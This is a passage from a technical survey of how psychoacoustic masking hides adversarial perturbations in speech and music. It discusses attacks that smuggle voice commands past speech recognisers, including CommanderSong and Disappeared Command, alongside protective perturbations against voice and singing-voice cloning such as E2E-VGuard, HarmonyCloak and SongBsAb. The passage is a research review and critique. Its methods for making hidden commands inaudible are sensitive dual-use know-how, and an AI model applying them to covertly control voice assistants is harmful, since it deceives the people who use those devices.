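So far, the recogniser has received the altered file directly. If a loudspeaker plays the file and a microphone records it, the room alters the signal on the way. Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *IMPERIO*, describe this as a convolution:

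x_h(n) = Σ x(m) · h(n − m)

Here h is the room impulse response, roughly what the microphone would pick up if the loudspeaker played a single click. The click arrives directly, then again as echoes from the walls and furniture. Each recorded sample is therefore a weighted sum of the loudspeaker's current sample and many earlier ones. The echoes strengthen some frequencies, weaken others and smear the sound in time.

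A perturbation optimised for the file alone can depend on details that the echoes destroy. When Qin and colleagues played their masked examples through simulated rooms, the success rate dropped from 100% to zero. An attacker who doesn't know the room can instead look for a perturbation that works on average over many simulated ones:

maximise E_h [P(y | (x + δ) * h)]

The asterisk stands for convolution, and E_h is the average over room responses h. A detail that helps in one room may disappear in another, so the perturbation has to be built from features that survive in most rooms and are strong enough to survive in the bad ones.

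The room filters the recording and the perturbation in the same way, so their relative levels stay roughly the same. Qin and colleagues use this argument to justify computing the threshold from the clean recording, although it is an approximation that requires most of the echo's energy to arrive within one frame. The recording therefore provides about the same masking as before, even though the attack needs a larger perturbation.

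In *IMPERIO*, masking thresholds made perturbations quieter but less effective. When played in one real room, perturbations prepared with the longest simulated echoes had an SNR of only 3.2 dB, averaged over short segments, or about half the power of the speech. Adding masking thresholds improved the SNR to 5.5 dB but raised the word error rate from 33.3% to 69.6%. Only 2 of the 20 examples worked perfectly, with or without the thresholds.

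In Qin and colleagues' simulated rooms, perturbations optimised for playback but not for masking succeeded 63% of the time. Adding masking lowered the success rate to about 50%, and roughly a fifth of the examples lost their robustness. Ettenhofer and colleagues' perturbations did well in simulation, but the standard versions never produced the exact target text in a real office. The simulated rooms may have left out something important, such as distortion from the loudspeaker and microphone.

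A record company usually faces an easier version of this problem, since a copyist can work directly from the released file.

### Cutting the perturbation back to the limit

Schwarzer, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, applied masking thresholds to an attack on denoisers, which are networks that remove background noise from speech. They enforced the thresholds by projection. After each gradient step, the program finds every bin where the perturbation exceeds the limit for that bin and reduces its magnitude to the limit, without changing its phase. This is stricter than a penalty, which raises the loss when the perturbation exceeds the limit but still allows it to. Schwarzer and colleagues also tried a method related to Qin and colleagues' penalty, but it did not perform as well.

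Because listeners in earlier studies had noticed masked perturbations, the researchers lowered every threshold by 12 dB, which cuts the permitted power to about one-sixteenth. They also included forward and backward masking, which allows slightly more perturbation just before and after loud sounds.

The 12 dB margin protects against some errors in the hearing model, but not the worst ones. In the earlier example of a 60 dB tone, noise at the threshold in every nearby bin was about 20 dB too loud overall, so lowering it by 12 dB still leaves it about 8 dB too loud. Also, because frames overlap, converting the clipped spectrum back into a waveform can slightly change the level in each bin and push some bins back above the limit.

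Schwarzer and colleagues attacked four denoisers and measured the results with STOI, a computed score of how intelligible speech is. Without an attack, the denoisers raised the score by about 0.04 on average. With the perturbation, they lowered it by between 0.49 and 1.25, often turning clear speech into gibberish. The attack worked even when the recording contained almost no background noise or echo.

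Full-SubNet+ was the most resistant model, but this seems to have been luck. Its gradients grew so large that the search for a perturbation became unstable, which makes the model harder to attack with this method but not necessarily with others.

A strict limit was workable here partly because any garbled output counted as success, whereas Schönherr and colleagues needed one particular sentence. When Schwarzer and colleagues tried to make a denoiser output a chosen utterance, a listener could hear at most a faint, robotic hint of it.

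The perturbations also worked only on the model they were made for, not on the other three or even on different versions of the same model. A record company that doesn't know which software a copyist will use would need perturbations that transfer much better.

Schwarzer and colleagues ran no listening test, so the claim that these perturbations are imperceptible is based on the hearing model, computed scores and published samples. In simulated playback through a room, they had to reduce the margin from 12 to 6 dB, and a slight crackling was sometimes audible in the speech.

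### Masking in voice protection

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *E2E-VGuard*, use the hinge penalty to protect speakers from voice cloning. Many cloning systems transcribe a recording automatically and then train on the audio together with the transcript. The protective perturbation interferes with both, so that the system learns the wrong voice and matches the sounds to the wrong words. The loss is

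L(x′) = L_asr(x′) + α · L_fea(x′) + β · L_psy(x′)

L_asr pushes the transcript towards a different text. In the untargeted version, L_fea measures how similar the protected recording's voice features are to the original's, so minimising it moves the two apart. L_psy is a hinge penalty like the one Qin and colleagues use. Zhang and colleagues also add a term for the perturbation's total size and keep a fixed upper limit, so masking is one of several constraints on the perturbation.

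On three commercial cloning services, the protection reduced the average similarity between the cloned voice and the real speaker from 0.689 to 0.203. Zhang and colleagues optimised the perturbation without access to those services, so its effect transferred to unfamiliar models, which did not happen in the attacks on denoisers. One likely reason is that they optimised it against several voice encoders at once.

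The two versions of E2E-VGuard had SNRs of 18.5 and 20.5 dB, better than all five earlier protections in the comparison. Their PESQ scores were 1.95 and 2.32, on a scale that goes up to 4.5. Two of the earlier methods scored 3.32 and 3.89, but they gave very little protection because they barely changed the cloned voice.

To measure what the audibility terms cost, Zhang and colleagues removed the masking penalty and the total-size term from the untargeted version:

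| | With both terms | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| SNR | 18.5 dB | 12.9 dB |
| PESQ | 1.95 | 1.54 |
| Similarity of the cloned voice (GPT-SoVITS) | 0.123 | 0.081 |
| Word error rate of the cloned speech (GPT-SoVITS) | 66.5% | 90.4% |

Against GPT-SoVITS, an open-source voice-cloning system, the masking and total-size terms together made the perturbation considerably quieter. They also weakened the protection somewhat, mainly by making the cloned speech easier to understand. Zhang and colleagues removed both terms at once, so the comparison can't show how much of the noise reduction came from masking. The total-size term may explain more of the higher SNR because it directly limits the perturbation's power.

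The protection also survived playback in a quiet room. Zhang and colleagues played protected speech through a laptop or phone and recorded it on a phone, with the laptop about a metre away. Clones trained on these recordings had an average similarity of 0.068 to the real speaker, compared with 0.485 for clones trained on unprotected speech recorded after playback. A protective perturbation can lose much of its detail and still spoil the clone, unlike a voice command, which fails if the room changes a single important word.

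## Why does music hide a perturbation better than speech?

Music usually hides a perturbation better than speech because it has strong sound in more parts of the spectrum for more of the time. A masking threshold is high only near a masker, so a recording with few maskers leaves most of the spectrum unmasked, and a pause leaves all of it unmasked. Schönherr and colleagues measured the difference between speech and music by running the same attack on both, but masking explains only part of their result.

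### How music fills the gaps

A speaker makes one sound at a time. During a vowel, most of the energy lies below about 4,000 Hz. An "s" fills the range above that for perhaps a tenth of a second, while the lower frequencies go nearly silent. A rock band covers both ranges at once, with bass and guitar in the low and middle frequencies and cymbals at the top.

One extra note can greatly raise the masking threshold. Suppose a flute plays a note with partials at 880 Hz (70 dB SPL) and 1,760 Hz (60 dB). At 1,250 Hz, roughly halfway between them on the Bark scale, Qin and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of 26 dB. If a guitar adds a 60 dB partial at 1,250 Hz, the threshold rises to 51 dB, which allows a perturbation with more than 300 times the power.

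Percussion covers many critical bands with a single hit, and its noisy sound masks better than a tone of the same level. But each hit is short. At 120 beats per minute, a hi-hat that plays twice per beat sounds every 250 milliseconds. Forward masking fades out in 100 to 200 milliseconds, according to *Disappeared Command* (Xu, Zhu and Yang, 2022), which describes an attack that hides voice commands under music. The cover from one hit can therefore run out before the next. Held notes from strings or an organ fill these gaps. They also keep the masking threshold steady from one frame to the next, which leaves fewer quiet moments just before a loud sound, where pre-echo is a problem.

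A perturbation is harder to hide during pauses in speech. A speaker may stop for half a second to breathe, which is much longer than forward masking lasts, so the masking threshold falls to the threshold in quiet. When a singer breathes, the band usually keeps playing and can still mask the perturbation.

Music producers also compress recordings, especially in pop, which narrows the difference between loud and quiet passages and keeps a song close to its peak level much of the time. The level of speech rises and falls with every syllable. Since the loudest point in a recording sets the assumed playback level, a heavily compressed song has high masking thresholds nearly throughout, while speech has them only on its loudest syllables.

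### Music that hides little

A solo flute has few of these advantages. Its high notes are close to pure tones, and their partials lie far apart. In the example above, the gap between 880 and 1,760 Hz is about 4.5 Bark. A man speaking at a pitch of 110 Hz produces a partial every 110 Hz, so a critical band around 1,250 Hz, which is about 200 Hz wide, usually contains two. A vowel may therefore hide more than the flute does in this part of the spectrum.

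Tones are also poor at hiding noise. *BNMusic* (Zuo, Møller and colleagues, 2025), a paper on generating music to cover everyday noise, cites a margin of 21 to 28 dB between a tone and the quieter noise it hides. A perturbation that sounds like a hiss would have to be very faint to go unheard under a flute.

Sparse piano music has the same weakness, and its masking also varies over time. A piano note starts abruptly and then dies away, and the masking threshold falls with it. In a slow piece with long rests, the perturbation has little masking at the end of each note and almost none before the next one.

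The assumed playback level makes this worse. A program that sets the peak of every recording to 96 dB SPL gives a quiet flute solo the same peak level as a rock song, so it overestimates how far the flute's masking spreads to higher frequencies.

### The same attack on speech and music

Schönherr and colleagues attacked Kaldi with 72 speech clips and 70 music clips, using one target text for all of them. After 500 steps, φ, the mean excess above the masking threshold, was lower for music at every tolerance λ:

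| λ | φ for speech | φ for music |
|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 10.11 dB | 4.92 dB |
| 20 dB | 5.49 dB | 3.39 dB |
| 10 dB | 4.70 dB | 2.98 dB |
| 0 dB | 3.05 dB | 2.02 dB |

At λ = 20 dB, the figure for music was 38% lower. The attack also came closer to its target text in music when the limit was strict. At λ = 10 dB, the word error rate was 92.69% for speech and 60.07% for music. At λ = 0, the rates were 138.21% and 77.08%.

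These error rates exaggerate music's advantage because the speaker's own words can raise the rate for speech above 100%, while instrumental music has no words to add.

A rate of 77.08% also means the attack on music mostly failed, and doubling the number of steps didn't help (the rate was then 77.60%). In the separate test that allowed up to 5,000 steps, music at λ = 0 had the most failures, with 9 out of 100. So music reduced the audible excess, but it didn't make a strict attack more likely to succeed.

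A bigger problem with the comparison is that a perturbation in speech has to stop Kaldi from recognising the existing words as well as make it recognise new ones. This typically requires a larger perturbation, so Schönherr and colleagues recommend music or birdsong as a carrier. A larger perturbation will exceed the threshold by more, even if the two recordings mask equally well.

φ can't separate these effects because it depends on both the perturbation's level and the threshold. The gap between speech and music was widest, at 5.2 dB, when the search ignored masking altogether. Steering the perturbation towards well-covered frequencies therefore can't be the main cause. Music's higher thresholds could explain the gap, and so could the smaller perturbation that it needs.

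When Schönherr and colleagues asked listeners to compare altered clips with the originals, the only clip whose masked versions often scored about as well as the original was a recording of twittering birds. Birdsong should be a poor masker because it consists mostly of short, high whistles with silence between them, so masking alone doesn't easily explain this result. The absence of words may also matter, though one clip out of nine is weak evidence. A cleaner experiment would keep the same words and add instruments.

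### Fitting the music to the perturbation

Attackers recognised early that songs are useful carriers. *CommanderSong* (2018) used 26 songs, including pop, rock, rap and soft music, and 12 commands such as "turn on GPS". It also includes a survey on whether people could understand the hidden commands. Making a command unintelligible is a lower standard than making it inaudible, because a listener may hear an odd crackle in a song without making out any words.

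*CommanderSong* used no hearing model, as Schönherr and colleagues point out, so it benefited only from whatever masking the song happened to provide. They compared its average SNR of 15.3 dB with 21.8 dB for their successful examples at λ = 20 dB, which means its perturbations had more than four times as much power relative to the recording. The recordings differed, and SNR is a poor guide to audibility, but the comparison suggests that choosing a song as the carrier does not by itself keep the perturbation small.

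Most attackers choose a recording and then look for a perturbation that it can hide. Xu and colleagues instead started from silence, optimised a sound that a speech recogniser would transcribe as a command, and then searched for music to cover it.

Their program assembles the music from synthesised notes, varying each note's pitch, instrument, duration and position. The number of notes depends on how many important syllables the command has, so "OK" gets two. For each combination, the program calculates the music's masking threshold and compares it with a corresponding curve for the command. It keeps the combination if the two match better than in any earlier one and the recogniser still outputs the command.

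The comparison uses the average absolute difference between the two curves, which is an odd choice for hiding a sound. It penalizes a threshold 10 dB too high as much as one 10 dB too low, although only the low one leaves the command unmasked. A hinge penalty would fit the purpose better because it would penalize only thresholds that are too low.

Xu and colleagues tested the commands on commercial speech recognisers from iFlytek, Tencent and Baidu. Without music, the services transcribed an average of 81.57% of the Chinese characters correctly. With music, this fell to 69.27%, because the notes also interfered with recognition. Most volunteers could not clearly make out the command under the music, but, as with *CommanderSong*, they may still have noticed a strange sound.

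### Music that covers ambient noise

Audio engineers have studied a similar problem for people who listen to music in noisy places. They can't change the noise, so they change the music to mask more of it. Berger, Badeau and Essid (2025), in *Perceptual Noise-Masking with Music through Deep Spectral Envelope Shaping*, trained a neural network to do this for headphones.

The network adjusts the music's level in each Bark band, by between −5 and +10 dB. Its main loss is

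L₀ = average of max(P_noise − θ, 0)

where P_noise is the level of the noise, θ is the music's masking threshold, and the average covers all frames and Bark bands. This is the same hinge penalty that Qin and colleagues use, except that the program raises the threshold and leaves the noise alone. The hearing model adds up masking from neighbouring bands and sets a lower threshold when the music is more tonal.

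The easiest way to reduce this loss is to turn everything up, so Berger and colleagues also limited the average change in the music's level during training, to 2, 1 or 0.5 dB in different versions. They tested the network on 10 hours of simulated listening, pairing music from many genres with noise from places such as restaurants, trains and construction sites. They compared it with an existing equaliser that boosts each exposed band separately and ignores the masking that neighbouring bands could provide.

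With limits of 2 and 1 dB, the network masked the noise better than the equaliser and changed the overall level less. With a limit of 0.5 dB, it no longer had a significant advantage in masking and did worse than the equaliser at low frequencies. Ordinary music evidently leaves some noise audible that a moderate change in the music's spectrum can mask. However, these results are predictions from a hearing model, and Berger and colleagues report no listening test.

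Zuo and colleagues did ask listeners. Their system, BNMusic, generates music to fit a repeating noise, such as a washing machine. It finds the loudest regions of the noise's spectrogram (a picture of how its spectrum changes over time) and uses an image-generating model to fill in music around them. It then replaces those regions with music too, so that the piece has strong sound at about the same times and frequencies as the noise. Finally, it raises the music's volume until the extra masking no longer seems worth the extra loudness.

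Listeners rated 50 samples from 1 to 5, with higher scores for less noticeable noise and better overall quality. Zuo and colleagues adjusted the volume of all the music by the same procedure:

| Music played over the noise | Noise rating | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen real music | 2.63 | 2.93 |
| MusicGen, guided by the noise | 2.68 | 2.97 |
| Riffusion, guided by the noise | 3.24 | 2.95 |
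| BNMusic | 3.84 | 3.67 |

MusicGen and Riffusion are general music generators. Riffusion's output followed the noise closely, which helped cover it but made the music less pleasant. Random music scored low, which shows that music must be strong at the same times and frequencies as the noise to hide it well.

Masking explains only part of BNMusic's success. Zuo and colleagues write that music can rarely mask a complex noise completely at a comfortable volume, so they also try to make the remaining noise sound like part of the music. A regular thump from a machine, for example, may pass for a drum. Similarly, a perturbation that sounds like a faint rustle might pass for a shaker in a dance track but would seem out of place behind a single speaker. This works less well on listeners who already know the song. The noise in these experiments was also much louder than a typical perturbation, and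 the system could compose music around it, whereas a record company has to work with an existing song.

### Hiding protection in instrumental music

HarmonyCloak, a system from the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, and Lehigh University, uses finished instrumental music as its own masker. It is meant to stop generative models from learning from the music. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) gives its objective, with w here for the model's parameters, as

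min over w, min over ‖δ‖ < ε of −log ∏ₜ f_w(xₜ | xₜ₋₁ + δₜ₋₁, …, xₜ₋ₚ + δₜ₋ₚ)

The model f_w predicts each step of the music from the previous p steps, and its loss is small when it predicts well. The protective perturbation δ brings the loss close to zero, so the model has almost no error to correct and learns almost nothing from the recording.

The formula limits only the overall size of δ. To use masking, HarmonyCloak divides the music into slices of about 10 milliseconds and finds the loudest note or strongest frequency in each, according to the Actuaries Institute's *Untrainable*. It then adds more perturbation under loud notes and less in quiet passages, always keeping it softer than the music. New Atlas' *HarmonyCloak slips silent poison into music to corrupt AI copies* likewise describes noise that adapts to each piece and stays below the threshold of hearing.

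Such short slices suit percussion because they mostly avoid pre-echo, but they have poor frequency resolution. They can only separate frequencies at least about 100 Hz apart, which is the width of an entire critical band in the bass.

Relying on one dominant frequency is conservative for a full band because it ignores masking from the other instruments, but it is safe only if the perturbation stays near that frequency. A loud bass note does little to hide a hiss at 5,000 Hz, even if the hiss is much quieter than the bass. MusicShield, a later system that also protects music from AI editing, calculates masking thresholds across time and frequency, so it can use masking from several instruments at once.

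## How does a backing track serve as a second masker, and what does it gain?

A backing track can hide a stronger perturbation in a singer's vocal, because listeners hear the two tracks together while SVC software works on the vocal alone. Chen and colleagues say nobody had used backing tracks this way before SongBsAb. Their program perturbs only the vocal, and the track that masks more sound at each time and frequency sets the limit on the perturbation. The protected songs scored well on computed measures of quality, but the scores were higher partly because the backing track was mixed in before they were computed.

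### Why only the vocal carries the perturbation

An SVC user first removes the backing track. The identity encoder then processes recordings of the singer being imitated, while a lyric encoder and a pitch encoder extract the words and melody from the song being covered. A decoder combines the three encoders' outputs into a new performance. A perturbation in the backing track would disappear with it, but one in the vocal reaches the encoders if it survives the separation.

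SongBsAb disrupts both the singer's identity and the lyrics, because someone copying a recording may want either. It picks the least similar singer of the opposite gender from a pool of candidates and moves the identity encoder's output towards that singer's. It also moves the lyric encoder's output towards those of ten recordings with different words. Chen and colleagues tried to disrupt the melody as well, but a perturbation large enough to mislead the pitch encoder noticeably changed the tune.

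The search minimises the losses for identity and lyrics together with an audibility penalty. It runs for 1,000 steps, which takes just under five minutes per recording on one graphics card. The program subtracts each loss's running mean and divides by its running standard deviation, so that the losses have a similar influence. Qin and colleagues' program keeps raising the weight of the masking penalty as long as the attack works. SongBsAb has no such step, so a search can end with some of the perturbation still above the threshold.

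### The joint threshold

Chen and colleagues start from a basic penalty that uses the voice as the only masker:

p(δ) = [1 / (T·F)] · Σₜ Σₖ max{0, P_δ(t,k) − θ_voice(t,k)}

T is the number of frames, F is the number of frequency bins, and P_δ is the perturbation's level in each bin. This is the hinge penalty from the attacks on speech, averaged over the whole recording.

The refined penalty replaces θ_voice with a joint threshold:

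θ(t,k) = max{θ_voice(t,k), θ_backing(t,k)}

If the backing track alone would hide a sound, the program treats the sound as hidden, whatever the singer is doing. The backing track affects the search only through this masking threshold, and the encoders never receive the track itself.

The effect depends on which track is louder in a particular bin. Here are four bins near 1,000 Hz, where the threshold in quiet is about 3 dB:

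| Bin | θ_voice | θ_backing | Joint threshold | Thresholds added as powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice dominant | 50 dB | 30 dB | 50 dB | 50.0 dB |
| Backing track dominant | 20 dB | 50 dB | 50 dB | 50.0 dB |
| Both equal | 40 dB | 40 dB | 40 dB | 43.0 dB |
| Both quiet | 3 dB | 3 dB | 3 dB | 6.0 dB |

Suppose the perturbation is at 45 dB in every bin. Where the backing track dominates, the excess is 25 dB under the basic penalty and zero under the refined one. The other three bins give the same result under both. The gain therefore comes only where the band is louder than the singer, such as during a cymbal crash above a vowel or a guitar chord that continues while the singer breathes. When both tracks stop, the perturbation is no better masked than it would be in speech.

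The last column adds the powers of the two tracks' thresholds, as Qin and colleagues do for maskers within one recording. The sum of two powers is at most twice the larger one, so the maximum rule is at most 3 dB stricter than adding powers. The difference falls to 0.4 dB when the thresholds are 10 dB apart. In quiet bins, adding powers would be a mistake. Each track's threshold already includes the threshold in quiet, so the sum would count it twice and allow 6 dB where a listener can hear sounds at 3 dB.

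A much larger error could come from the assumed playback level. The program has to measure both tracks against the same reference level. If it shifted each track separately to a peak of 96 dB SPL, a backing track mixed 10 dB below the voice would be treated as equally loud, and its threshold would be at least 10 dB too high wherever its notes mask the perturbation. The published formulas don't specify how the program aligns the two levels. Computing one threshold from the finished mix would avoid the problem.

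### What listeners hear with two maskers

Experiments on combined maskers mostly suggest that the maximum rule is slightly too strict. *Additivity of masking in normally hearing and hearing-impaired subjects* (1995) tested how well listeners could detect a short 4,000 Hz tone under noise, under another tone of the same frequency, or under both. The two maskers were set to be equally effective alone. Adding their energies predicts that the combination will raise the threshold by 3 dB. The actual increase was up to 3 or 4 dB greater, so the maximum rule would set the threshold up to about 6 or 7 dB too low. The researchers attribute the extra masking to listeners using different cues to detect a tone in noise and a tone in another tone.

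When maskers don't overlap the signal in time, their effects can add up much more. In the same study, a burst of noise before the tone and another after it together raised the threshold by up to 15 dB more than the predicted 3 dB for people with normal hearing. The likely cause is compression, meaning that the basilar membrane's response grows more slowly than the sound that drives it. If each masker is compressed before their effects combine, the signal has to become much stronger to match the combined effect. Plack and O'Hanlon (2003), in *Forward Masking Additivity and Auditory Compression at Low and High Frequencies*, use the same reasoning to measure compression, since without it two equally effective forward maskers would raise the threshold only 3 dB above its level with either one alone.

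The 1995 study suggests that the same mechanism may operate for simultaneous maskers whose frequencies are well below the signal's. A bass guitar and a low voice could then hide more of a high-pitched perturbation together than the sum of their powers predicts. *Additivity of auditory masking using Gaussian-shaped tones* reports consistent preliminary data, in which up to four brief maskers at different frequencies produced up to 15 dB of extra masking. These maskers were very short pulses, so the result may not apply to held notes.

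A second masker can also make a sound easier to hear. Fastl and Bechly (1983), in *Suppression in simultaneous masking*, found that adding one sometimes lowered the masked threshold, because one masker weakened the other's effect. The drop occurred only at frequencies below the maskers, was much smaller than in experiments where masker and signal did not overlap, and shrank as the test tone got longer. Still, a sound hidden by the singer alone won't always stay hidden when the band joins in, although the maximum rule assumes it will.

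A safety margin of a few decibels when combining two masking thresholds doesn't make up for the much larger errors in the individual thresholds, especially when a loud tone is masking noise.

### Comparison with speech protection

No earlier system protected songs from SVC, so Chen and colleagues compared SongBsAb with two systems that protect speech. *Defending Your Voice* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) adds noise to a speaker's recordings so that voice conversion software cannot make other people's speech sound like that speaker. This method, which Chen and colleagues call AttackVC, limits the max-norm of the perturbation.

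*AntiFake* (Yu, Zhai and Zhang, 2023) also aimed to prevent imitation, and reported a protection rate above 95% against speech synthesisers, including unfamiliar ones. It moves the voice's features towards those of another speaker, chosen by combining a computed comparison with human judgments. It constrains changes to some frequency bands more strictly than others and tries to maximise SNR, but it doesn't calculate a masking threshold from the recording. Neither method tries to disrupt the words.

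The tests used a Chinese and an English collection of singing, with 2,000 pairs of target singer and source recording from each. Chen and colleagues picked the pairs on which the SVC models imitated the singer best. They counted a conversion as successful if its voice similarity was at least 0.41 and its word error rate was no higher than the average without protection. For the Chinese recordings and an SVC model called Lora-SVC, the results were:

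| | No protection | AttackVC | AttackVC-W | AntiFake | SongBsAb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target singer | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Word error rate of the lyrics | 13.9% | 13.9% | 13.1% | 13.2% | 76.1% |
| Reduction in successful conversions | – | 9.4% | 44.5% | 68.0% | 99.3% |
| SNR of the protected target recording | – | −5.0 dB | 10.1 dB | 24.6 dB | 26.5 dB |
| PESQ of the protected target recording | – | 2.0 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 3.9 |

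(The printed formula for the reduction divides by all conversions. A figure of 99% would then require almost every unprotected conversion to have a word error rate at or below the average, so the denominator is probably only those that succeeded without protection.)

AttackVC-W, Chen and colleagues' variant of AttackVC, changes the waveform directly. The original changes a spectral description of the voice and then reconstructs a waveform, which can damage the perturbation. The reconstruction also makes AttackVC's SNR misleading. Two sounds can have the same spectrum but different phases, and subtracting one from the other then leaves a large difference that a listener may barely notice. If the phases were completely unrelated, the SNR would be −3 dB even with no perturbation. This probably explains why AttackVC had a far worse SNR than AttackVC-W but a better PESQ score.

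Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other SVC models on both collections. SongBsAb reduced successful conversions by 97.3% to 99.4%, while AntiFake reduced them by 68.0% to 79.1%. Much of that difference comes from the lyrics, which AntiFake does not target, but SongBsAb was also better at disrupting identity in every case. SongBsAb's PESQ scores ranged from 3.7 to 4.4, compared with 1.9 to 3.4 for AntiFake.

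In these tests the defender knew which encoders the copyist would use. SongBsAb can also optimise against several encoders at once and penalise perturbations that work only when many frames act together, since these tend to fail on unfamiliar models. With these additions it beat both speech methods on unknown identity encoders. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to AntiFake's lack of an encoder ensemble, but *AntiFake* describes using one, as they acknowledge elsewhere in their paper. Their explanation therefore needs re-examining, though the result may be correct.

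Chen and colleagues also played protected vocals through three loudspeakers and recorded them with two phones 2 metres away. The protection still reduced successful conversions by at least 85% with every combination of loudspeaker and phone. The reduction was smaller, at 68.9%, against a copyist who retrained both the encoders and the decoder to undo the protection.

None of this isolates the backing track's contribution, because the three systems use different losses to disrupt the voice and different limits on the perturbation. It is also unclear whether Chen and colleagues scored complete songs or vocals alone. They say the figures are for protected singing voices, but SongBsAb's 3.9 is close to their scores for complete songs and far from the 2.1 they report for vocals alone, so the figures in the table are almost certainly for songs. If they instead scored AttackVC and AntiFake on vocals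 alone, the comparison would greatly exaggerate SongBsAb's advantage in quality.

### A better limit or an easier listening condition?

Chen and colleagues tested the joint threshold more directly. They made one set of protected vocals with the basic penalty and another with the refined one, then scored each set before and after adding the backing track.

We can see what the joint threshold adds only by comparing the two penalties under the same listening condition. When both sets had the backing track, the refined penalty gave higher SNR and PESQ than the basic one, for both target and source recordings. This is the best evidence that using the backing track during the search helps. Chen and colleagues chart the difference but don't state the basic penalty's scores, so the size of the gain is hard to judge from their discussion.

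The improvement in SNR is slightly surprising because the joint threshold is never lower than the voice's own, and a looser limit should allow a more powerful perturbation. The way SongBsAb balances its losses may explain it. A looser threshold makes the penalty smaller and probably less variable. Dividing the penalty by a smaller standard deviation gives each remaining decibel of excess more weight, so the search may reduce that excess more aggressively.

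Chen and colleagues don't report how well the two versions protected the voice in this test. A fair comparison would hold the protection constant, because a quieter perturbation is less impressive if it also protects the voice less.

With the refined penalty, protected target vocals had a PESQ of 2.1 when scored alone and over 4.0 when scored as part of a song. The songs had a median PESQ of 4.1 and a median SNR of 26.3 dB. Chen and colleagues reasonably take the increase as evidence of how much a backing track can hide. But it can't be credited to the joint threshold, because the perturbation is identical in both cases and only the added music differs. Adding the same music to vocals made with the basic penalty would raise their scores too.

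With a score of 2.1, these vocals are also noisy on their own. Speech protected by E2E-VGuard, without any music, scored about the same. The recordings and perturbations differ, but there is little sign that SongBsAb's perturbation is unusually faint. SongBsAb relies on the backing track to mask it, which the refined penalty allows.

For SNR, the effect of mixing is easy to calculate. Let P_v, P_b and P_δ be the average powers of the vocal, backing track and perturbation. The vocal alone has an SNR of 10 log₁₀(P_v/P_δ). If the vocal and backing track are uncorrelated, their powers add in the mix, so

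SNR_song = 10 log₁₀[(P_v + P_b)/P_δ] = SNR_vocal + 10 log₁₀(1 + P_b/P_v)

The added term contains no δ. An equally loud backing track has P_b = P_v, which raises the SNR by 10 log₁₀ 2, or 3 dB, with the perturbation unchanged. For a protected vocal with an SNR of 20 dB, the result depends only on the level of the band:

| Backing track relative to the vocal | SNR of the song |
|---|---|
| 10 dB quieter | 20.4 dB |
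| Equally loud | 23.0 dB |
| 6 dB louder | 27.0 dB |
| 10 dB louder | 30.4 dB |

Chen and colleagues merge the two tracks into mono before scoring. Averaging them lowers the music and the perturbation equally, so it doesn't affect this calculation.

A backing track raises the SNR by the same amount whether or not it masks anything, which makes SNR figures for songs hard to compare with those for speech. If the backing track in SongBsAb were as loud as the vocal, then in a song with an SNR of 26.3 dB, the vocal alone would have an SNR of 23.3 dB. With a louder backing track, the vocal's SNR would be even lower.

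PESQ doesn't follow such a simple formula because it is designed to model hearing. A rise in PESQ can reflect real masking, but it combines the effects of the joint threshold and mixing unless both versions are scored as songs.

### One tune for every voice

The Chinese and English collections contain only unaccompanied singing, so Chen and colleagues took one backing track, "Amazing Grace", and, for each vocal, cut a random excerpt of the same length. They used the same excerpt to compute the joint threshold and as the accompaniment in the song they scored.

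This means the main quality results test only one accompaniment, and an unusual one, because nobody arranged it for the voices it covers. In a real arrangement, musicians often play the singer's notes, so many of their partials fall at the same frequencies as the voice's. Under the maximum rule, a guitar that doubles the melody at the same level adds hardly any room for a perturbation. An unrelated tune is more likely to have partials in the gaps between the singer's, where they raise the threshold most. "Amazing Grace" could therefore hide more than a matching accompaniment with the same instruments.

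A dance track with constant percussion covers far more of the spectrum than a gentle hymn arrangement. Arrangers also choose when the band plays. A real song may have a full chorus and then a verse with one quiet piano, while a random excerpt has no relation to the singer's phrases. We can't tell from one tune how much these choices matter. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that backing tracks may differ in how much they mask, and that they didn't test different instruments or levels because they lacked suitable recordings.

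On songs from several genres in another collection, MUSDB18, SongBsAb reduced successful imitation of the singer by 85% to 100%, with the smallest effect on pop. It reduced successful copying of the lyrics by 74% for electronic music and by nearly 100% for the other genres. These figures measure protection, and there are no quality scores by genre to show where the perturbation was best hidden.

Even with "Amazing Grace" as a second masker, the perturbation doesn't stay entirely below the joint threshold. The audibility penalty starts at zero, before any perturbation is added, jumps in the first steps as the search makes large changes to mislead the encoders, then falls to an average of 0.056. Because the penalty doesn't return to zero, some bins still exceed their limit, although Chen and colleagues describe SongBsAb as keeping perturbations below the hearing threshold at all frequencies.

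The penalty's definition implies that it is in decibels. If so, the average of 0.056 dB is small, and far below the excess that Schönherr and colleagues' attack left in music, although they used a different hearing model. But the excess may be concentrated in a few bins. If only one bin in a hundred were above the threshold, the average excess in those bins would be 5.6 dB, or 56 dB if it were only one in a thousand.

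## When does the accompaniment fail to hide the perturbation?

The joint threshold assumes that a listener hears the backing track at the same time as the vocal, in the same ears, and at the level the program used. A listener may instead hear the vocal alone, the two tracks from different directions, a rest in the music, or a new mix. Researchers have tested how separating a mix affects watermarks in vocals and how denoising affects protected speech. Evidence on the other situations comes from hearing experiments with tones and noise, so applying it to protective perturbations is an inference.

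### The vocal on its own

The perturbation can become audible when the vocal is played without the backing track, because only the voice then masks it. Record companies sometimes release a cappella versions, and anyone can extract the vocal from a song with source-separation software, which estimates the individual tracks in a finished mix. In the earlier bin near 1,000 Hz, the perturbation was at 45 dB, the backing track's threshold was 50 dB and the voice's was 20 dB. Without the backing track, the perturbation is 25 dB above the voice's threshold. The low PESQ score for protected vocals alone is consistent with this, although Chen and colleagues asked listeners about noise only in songs that included the backing track.

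An a cappella release contains the whole perturbation, but software that separates the vocal from a mix may remove some of it. This matters for protection as well as sound quality, because a copyist has to separate the song before converting the voice. Chen and colleagues assume that copyists can easily extract the vocal, but they didn't test separation. They tested two kinds of compression, added noise, and AudioPure, which adds noise to a recording and then uses a generative model to remove it. There was nothing to separate in their two main collections, which contain unaccompanied singing.

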